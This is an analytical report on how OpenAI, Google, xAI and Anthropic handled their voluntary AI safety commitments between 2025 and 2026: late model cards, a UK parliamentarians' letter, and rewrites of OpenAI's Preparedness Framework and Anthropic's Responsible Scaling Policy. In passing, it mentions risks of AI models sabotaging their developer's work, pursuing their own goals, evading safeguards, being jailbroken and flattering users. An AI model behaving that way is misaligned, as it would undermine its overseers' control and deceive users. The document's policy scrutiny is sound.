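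It is a poor defence to say that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI advertised it as substantially better than GPT-4o at front-end coding, with paid graders preferring its websites 80% of the time. OpenAI had published a safety evaluation of GPT-4o, which found some risks below the level that would prevent release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a new report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. By OpenAI's reasoning, a developer with one frontier model could release any number of slightly weaker ones, each better than the last, without publishing a safety report on any of them.

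On 14 May, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The page had figures on false statements, harmful content and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented it as a response to critics who said the company didn't take safety seriously. OpenAI called the results a subset of its evaluations. It had rewritten its Preparedness Framework the month before, so critics had more than one reason to complain.

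xAI took longer than either. Musk introduced Grok 4 on 9 July and claimed it was smarter than almost all graduate students, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, xAI's chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", which nobody mentioned during the hour-long demonstration. A week later Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had published no safety testing for Grok 4 or for its earlier models. xAI had never joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. It didn't reply to Fortune.

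xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI still had no safety report for the model, so either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online after the date on its first page. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* described it as the company's first model card and called it disappointing.

### The lawmakers' letter

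On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties, including former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

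They asked Google for three things:

- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release
- to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so

The first request addressed the central issue, because Google's defence depended on not counting an experimental release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and stood by its testing and reporting. In the statements that TIME and Nolan quote, it accepted neither the definition nor a timetable. It partly met the last request by naming four testers to TIME and admitting when AISI got the model. That was more than reporters had obtained in April, so the letter, or the press interest in it, probably had some effect.

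Sixty signatures is a modest number for a parliament with well over a thousand members, and some lawmakers signed after PauseAI supporters emailed them. PauseAI's focus on Google is also little evidence of which company behaved worst. Joseph Miller, who directs the group's British branch, told TIME that other companies' apparent violations worried it too and that it focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. Miller wanted the government to replace company pledges with "real regulation".

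Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025, a month before Google released the model, the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans in order to align itself with the Trump administration. Neither TIME nor Nolan, writing on the day of the letter, reported any step by ministers or by Parliament as a whole. The letter's signatories could embarrass Google but had no power to fine it or make it answer.

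Some pressure for legislation predated the affair. In the issue that criticised Google, Transformer also reported that the chair of the Commons technology committee was urging the government to bring forward its AI safety bill, and that a California committee had unanimously passed SB-53. Neither development is evidence that lawmakers were punishing Google.

Google's customers had little reason to leave, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was free to try and, by many accounts, the best model in the world when it came out. One reader commented under Transformer's article that they had been using it a lot and would have to work out whether they could ethically continue. Even if many people had shared that concern, Google might still have gained users that month, because the model's quality was attracting others.

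Staff departures are also hard to attribute. Transformer cited a Wired article which reported that several of Google's product reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns about various launches. Wired published the article in the week of the Gemini release, so the reviewers can't have quit over the missing model card.

### The White House scorecard

The scores that Wang and colleagues gave sixteen companies on their White House commitments don't cover these lapses, because they stop at the end of 2024, almost three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google came third with 76.7%, behind OpenAI and Anthropic and well above the average of 53%.

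A later cut-off might not have changed Google's score. The researchers took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the commitments. Seven of the questions cover whether a company publicly reports its model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, effects on society and adversarial testing, but none of them covers when it does so. A company that publishes a full report three weeks or six months after release can get the same seven points as one that publishes on the day of release.

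Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on only 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and companies can exploit that vagueness.

Counting only public evidence also made some companies look worse than they were. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because both had published agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google didn't get it, although Nolan and Kahn report that it had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini to evaluate. Other questions inflated some scores. A company that made no models for generating sound or images automatically got all four points for labelling such content, which added 13 percentage points to its score.

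The scores are still useful for comparing how much companies disclose. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and OpenAI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Google earned a high score by disclosing more than most companies, even though it published the card for its best model late.

### Release and report dates

If criticism had taught companies to publish on time, the gap between release and report should have shrunk after the spring of 2025.

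| System | Developer | Public release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days; 34 for detailed evaluations |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | No system card; some results by 14 May 2025 | About a month for partial results |
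| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | A day at most |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (date on card) | 42 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Same day | None |

OpenAI published promptly for GPT-5, but it had also done so for GPT-4.5, two days after the late Deep Research card. This record suggests that OpenAI usually reports on its flagship models on time and is laxer about products it can classify as something else, more than it suggests that the company learned a lesson. Its treatment of products like Deep Research, which add new abilities to an existing model, is a better test of whether it did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, covers the closest successor, an agent that combines Deep Research with control of a web browser.

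The same two dates for Google's flagship models after Gemini 2.5 Pro would show whether it changed its practice. The count should start on the day the public can first use a model, because a company could otherwise hide any delay by calling the first few weeks a preview. In April 2025, Google said it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out versions that Google had adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

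xAI's conduct did change. Having published no cards before Grok 4, it went on to produce xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. These dates establish that xAI now writes reports, not that it publishes them on time. The Grok 4.1 card, for instance, describes a model that was already available to the public.

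Criticism may have contributed to the change, since Fortune reported the missing tests a month before the date on the first card. But xAI soon also had a legal reason to report. xAI (2025) states in its framework, updated on 30 December 2025, that it complies with California's new transparency law for frontier AI. Its cards from 2026 are therefore weak evidence that public disapproval alone makes a company keep its commitments.

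## April and May 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite their safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both published new versions of their safety frameworks in the spring of 2025, less than a month apart, and each loosened some of its promises. Such changes are harder to notice than a missing model card, because a reader has to compare two versions of a long technical document and know which differences matter.

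### OpenAI's old and new rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to tracking four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would grade each danger from "low" to "critical", before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every grade after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if every grade was "high" or lower. On 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the limit on development in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

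Ten weeks later OpenAI replaced the scheme with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical.

| Matter | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
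|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with a limit on release | Left to usage rules and investigations of misuse | Looser |
| Release of a dangerous model | Tests must show "medium" risk or less after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Better method, vaguer standard |
| Worst-case tests | On versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | On a version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning in some cases | Looser |
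| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Looser |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Dropped in favour of continuous red-teaming | Looser |
| Self-replicating models | Tracked, with limits on release and development | A subject for research | Looser |
| Models that pursue goals of their own | One sentence, on critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability | Stricter |
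| Record of safeguards | A grade on a scorecard | A separate report on each safeguard and how well it works | Stricter |
| Staff access | Reports visible within the company, with redactions | Staff may also ask for summaries and report violations | Stricter |

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a model with "critical" persuasion ability, able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, would be a powerful weapon for controlling nations. By April 2025 it had decided that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for tracking a danger, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI didn't explain which criterion persuasion failed. A model that writes passable propaganda would probably fail on severity, but it is hard to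 see how the "critical" model OpenAI described in 2023 would.

The release rule changed less than the press suggested. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to a model's risk grade after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its grade enough. It would have checked this by rerunning the same tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI now rightly calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a plain question about making a weapon would pass, even if a user could easily trick it into answering.

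Under the new rules, OpenAI assesses the safeguards themselves, for instance by having experts try to break them. This is a better method, but requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk is a poor standard to hold a company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed comparison on a specialist forum, objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

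OpenAI also made its critical threshold for hacking stricter and raised the one for AI research a long way. A model used to count as critical for hacking if it could find and exploit flaws of every severity in all software. Now it only needs to do so in many well-defended critical systems. For AI research, a model was previously critical if it could do the research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computation. The new threshold requires either a superhuman research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

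The new biology thresholds leave a gap. The old "high" grade covered models that enabled an expert to develop a new threat. The new High threshold covers only models that help novices make known threats, and helping experts counts as Critical only if the new threat is "highly dangerous". Helping an expert make a moderately dangerous new pathogen would therefore not put a model over either threshold.

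### Promises OpenAI had reportedly ignored

Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of material, and it can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, because a determined attacker might fine-tune a model too. Under the new framework, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests. It gives releasing a model's weights as an example of when it would also test fine-tuned versions. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or otherwise derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly.

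The exemption is sensible for a minor adjustment, such as a change of tone. It is riskier when OpenAI trains a model to be good at something like laboratory biology, because the company may not know how much the model has improved without testing it.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had never kept its promises to test fine-tuned versions of its models and to have independent audits. If so, the rewrite didn't change how OpenAI tested its models, but it removed wording that critics could have used to show that OpenAI was breaking its promises. The forum post calls the new language on outside checks "weaker but more honest". That seems fair, although OpenAI could also have made the old language honest by starting the audits.

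OpenAI's new framework is a better guide for engineers than the old one. It addresses risks inside the company that the old one barely covered, and its tests of safeguards are more realistic. But it is a worse promise to outsiders, because OpenAI's own judgement now replaces several requirements that people could check.

### The clause about rivals

The angriest comments concerned a new section on what OpenAI may do if a competitor is less careful. Another developer might develop or release a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on four conditions:

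- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this
- it judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Safeguards inconvenience honest users, such as biologists whose questions a model wrongly refuses. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards inconvenience those users while preventing very little harm.

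But the conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50. Attackers can use the rival's model whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI might conclude that weakening its safeguards would add little to the overall risk. It could then weaken them until they stopped only 51 attempts and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the minimum for all of them.

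OpenAI would find it difficult to meet the first condition honestly, since companies publish so little about their safeguards, but it judges for itself whether it has met all four. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay safer than its rivals, but still approves of the clause, arguing that a public promise to do so, with supporting information, is better than none. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

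OpenAI did not need the clause when it wrote it. It said in the same document that even without any safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has invoked the clause since. If it has, its own rules required it to announce this publicly.

Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the other developer.

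### Reactions to OpenAI's rewrite

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the change on fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X, as Goldman and Kahn reported. He was still "overall happy" that the company had updated the framework, an update he thought had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Several other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework and for paying more attention to dangers such as models that evade their safeguards.

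Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, responded to the rival clause by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Neither discusses the four conditions in the remarks Goldman and Kahn quote.

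People were more evenly divided over the removal of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children or people living under authoritarian governments. But an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who was not authorised to speak publicly, thought it reasonable to handle the problem through the company's terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the removal, though it raises some concern about models that manipulate or deceive.

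Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their policies just as their models were "inching up" on it. OpenAI did expect greater dangers when it changed its framework, describing itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. But the framework still covered the dangers OpenAI thought were closest, including biological weapons and hacking, so her objection applies mainly to persuasion.

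OpenAI defended the new framework in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that it focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for minimising them. The company said it would deal with persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also said, in the same week that it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

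A few days before the new framework appeared, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They were opposing OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control, not responding to the rewrite.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined the AI Safety Levels for its current models (ASL-2) and for the next stage of danger (ASL-3). It thought definitions of all the later levels would soon be out of date, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and to do the same at each later level.

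The order mattered because once a company has built a powerful model, it wants to sell it and can choose tests that the model will pass. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to decide what counted as too dangerous before it knew which answer would suit it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. It redefined the levels as sets of safeguards rather than classes of model. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and would instead argue case by case that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. Six months of accumulated improvements would now trigger a full assessment, up from three. A model's ability to replicate itself became a reason to investigate further, where previously it had required stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research, and widened the role of outside experts.

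At the same time, Anthropic listed the ways it had not fully complied with the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others were not designed to establish a required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such a list, and outside critics would have struggled to compile it. But Anthropic responded to some of the lapses by relaxing the rules, for example by allowing more time between assessments.

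In the change log of the 31 March 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat steps, so matching tests to levels would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

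Less than two months later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete, an online publication, noticed that the 2023 promise was now due. In its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had dropped the promise before the release, but its change log dates the explicit decision to more than five months after the October revision.

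Anthropic added after publication that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, which was true. In the version in force at the time, one such threshold was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately well-resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic left most details of the required safeguards for a future update. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold. Anthropic had not set those out, so it had done only part of what it promised in 2023. When it announced that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, outsiders had no predefined tests they could use to check that conclusion.

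The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy must propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic describes as independent. This procedure prevents casual changes, but it doesn't give a say to anyone who relied on the old promise.

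### Theft by insiders

On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to guard against. The new version excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

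The removal of "highly" mattered because Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered an ordinary employee with no foreign backing who could ask for temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against insiders without such access, and further work on those with it as the company prepared for higher security levels.

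Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights, which relatively few employees could carry out. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mostly that the models might sabotage its work from within, which doesn't require theft.

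The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but Anthropic can fix a jailbreak on its own servers, while it can't take back stolen weights. A single thief who put them online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere in the same policy that people can probably remove a model's safeguards easily once they can fine-tune it freely.

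The timing suggests that Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one and wanted to release the model. Staff preparing for the release may also have examined the standard closely for the first time and found part of it unnecessary. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic's security met the old wording on 13 May, which the published policy doesn't show.

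### Where the companies disclosed the changes

Both companies published their new policies in full, with change logs, so neither hid the text. They gave the changes very different prominence.

| Change | In the announcement or version history | In the change log |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival is careless | Yes | Yes, under the word "clarify" |
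| OpenAI narrows tests on fine-tuned versions | No | No |
| OpenAI makes outside audits discretionary | No | No |
| OpenAI drops yearly drills | No | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Only the replacement | Yes, with reasons |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | Yes, as a "minor revision" | Yes, with reasons |

OpenAI openly announced its two most controversial changes. Its own list of changes left out two others, both to commitments that, according to the forum comparison, it had not been following. Anthropic gave reasons for both of its 2025 changes in its change logs, but the March entry in its version history reported a new commitment without mentioning that Anthropic had dropped an old one. Obsolete had to correct its article to acknowledge that a document linked from the version history page discussed the change.

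Fortune, a business magazine, put persuasion in its headline and covered the fine-tuning change in one paragraph. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, from the specialist news site The Decoder, mentioned neither. It covered the rival clause in one sentence and gave one of the four conditions, that overall risk must not increase. Fortune gave none of the conditions and wrote that OpenAI might release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does extend to models with Critical abilities, but it permits weaker safeguards only if OpenAI judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Readers of the two articles would have formed quite different ideas of how far OpenAI had retreated.

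Anthropic's broken promise became public on the day it fell due, seven weeks after the company had dropped it. Obsolete notes that TIME also covered the new model that day and reported that it was the first to trigger ASL-3 safeguards. General readers were therefore more likely to hear that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards than that it had dropped a promise about the next safety level.

### Whether obscurity protected the companies

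No known reaction to either rewrite went beyond criticism. Goldman and Kahn mention no resignation, lost contract or official inquiry over OpenAI's changes. But they published the day after the new framework appeared, and Obsolete published on the day of Anthropic's release, so neither report would include later consequences.

Even a resignation in the following months would be hard to attribute to the framework unless the person leaving mentioned it, because OpenAI faced other criticism in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, and there were complaints that an update had made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it. The politicians in Goldman and Kahn's article, some members of the European Parliament, were also worried about persuasion, but they were complaining about a draft code under the EU's AI Act.

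The response may have been muted because most people can't read these documents well enough to object. The coverage partly supports this explanation. Headlines focused on OpenAI's decision to stop testing for mass manipulation, which was easy to understand, even though some specialists considered the change harmless. It takes much longer to explain why anyone should fine-tune a model for misuse before releasing it, or which employees count as sophisticated insiders.

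But the persuasion change was easy to understand and a national magazine reported it prominently, so obscurity can't explain why the only recorded response was criticism. Customers may not have cared, or they may have had no better alternative.

Specialists could understand the changes, and several liked the new framework overall. OpenAI had loosened promises but also made improvements its critics wanted, so Adler offered praise along with his complaint. An employee who might have resigned over the fine-tuning tests alone would also have had to consider the new safeguards for models used inside the company.

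Distrust may also have softened the reaction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reflects an existing belief that OpenAI abandoned its promises whenever convenient, and that the framework was too weak to constrain it anyway. Someone who never relied on a promise loses little when the company withdraws it. Anthropic had more trust to lose, because its founders had left OpenAI over safety. If its staff accepted the revisions, it was not because they couldn't understand the change log.

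## February 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 revisions loosened some tests and safeguards but kept the central promise. The opening lines of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which does not contain that promise.

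The new version has two lists of safeguards. The first contains those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do. The second contains those it thinks every frontier developer would have to adopt to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the safeguards for future, more dangerous models are on the second list.

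### What Anthropic removed and kept

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in place. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. It kept the official responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's exit agreements had done until 2024.

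Most of what Anthropic removed concerned the future. The old policy sketched the safeguards for levels above ASL-3, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now only recommends that standard to the industry. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the two texts for the research organisation GovAI.

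One deleted threshold could have applied much sooner. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before deleting the threshold, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than the company would like.

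Avoiding the old threshold isn't a very good explanation for the change, although the timing looks suspicious. The threshold would have required a document, not a pause, and Anthropic was already publishing a similar document, a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The new policy also requires Anthropic to report regularly on dangers including sabotage. However, the company no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may now report that a risk is high and continue anyway.

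### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Version 3.0 does contain some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

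| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
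| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing about delay |

People would most want a promise in the last situation, which may well be the most likely. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within a few months of a highly capable model, and one rival has almost no safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to wait, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it would have to wait until it could strongly argue that the risk was contained, but that duty would end once it no longer believed it had a significant lead, even if its safeguards weren't ready.

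Uncertainty also favours continuing, because Anthropic must have "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies before it is required to delay, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it is clearly ahead.

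The old footnote on competitors let Anthropic relax its safeguards only in response to a careless rival. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic is now willing to cross a danger threshold first. He is right if the race is close, but not if Anthropic has the clear lead that the appendix describes.

### Risk reports, outside reviewers and a roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment mainly with promises to disclose information. It said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models, and any internal model that poses significant risks beyond theirs. Unlike a system card, which describes one model's tests, a Risk Report must also estimate the overall danger after safeguards and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it. Covering internal models is an improvement because a model can do damage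 inside a company long before anyone else uses it.

The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks. If they use that argument and also judge the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

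Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether the cuts are that extensive. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete text, but they can't stop Anthropic from going ahead. They receive the text within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so they may publish their criticism after Anthropic has already gone ahead.

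Anthropic was already running trial reviews when it announced the policy, although none of its models required one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, defended the late trigger for mandatory review, arguing that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, and that a poor reviewer with access to secrets could do harm that Anthropic would struggle to answer in public. These are fair reasons for caution in the first year, but weaker reasons for keeping the trigger at a capability level that models might reach only when review is most urgent.

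The last addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. They included:

- starting "moonshot" research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers
- finding ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme for reporting flaws
- keeping central records of all important AI development work, and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
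- publishing proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as the risks grow

Anthropic described these as goals on which it would publicly grade itself, "not hard commitments." It may change them, though it said it would "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it couldn't meet it.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic mainly argued in the policy that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

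The argument is sound if a careless rival is close behind and Anthropic's presence at the front does a lot of good. Outsiders can't easily check either condition. Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than the others can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic answers that only outside governance of the whole industry can solve the problem. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, the company should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it is.

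In its announcement, Anthropic gave three more reasons for acting when it did. It had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

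Federal politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

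Karnofsky put more weight on how the old policy affected the people applying it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would need safeguards that it couldn't build, and would have to pause. Everyone assessing the model knew this, so they were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the company to be able to say that a model was dangerous without shutting itself down. He also thought that an unreachable target did little to motivate staff. The ASL-3 rules had worked, in his view, because stopping people from tricking a model into helping with weapons was hard but achievable.

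He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause on its own, but he doubted that anyone could describe them in advance well enough to promise a pause. He thought that pausing alone at that time would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason to worry about any rule that punishes a company for an honest finding. It is also evidence that the old policy constrained Anthropic, because people there felt the pressure only when they expected the rule to have consequences. Without those consequences, it is easier to report a danger honestly, but there is much less reason to reduce the danger before the next model is ready. Karnofsky accepts that it is an open question whether public goals will motivate the company as strongly as the threat of a delay did.

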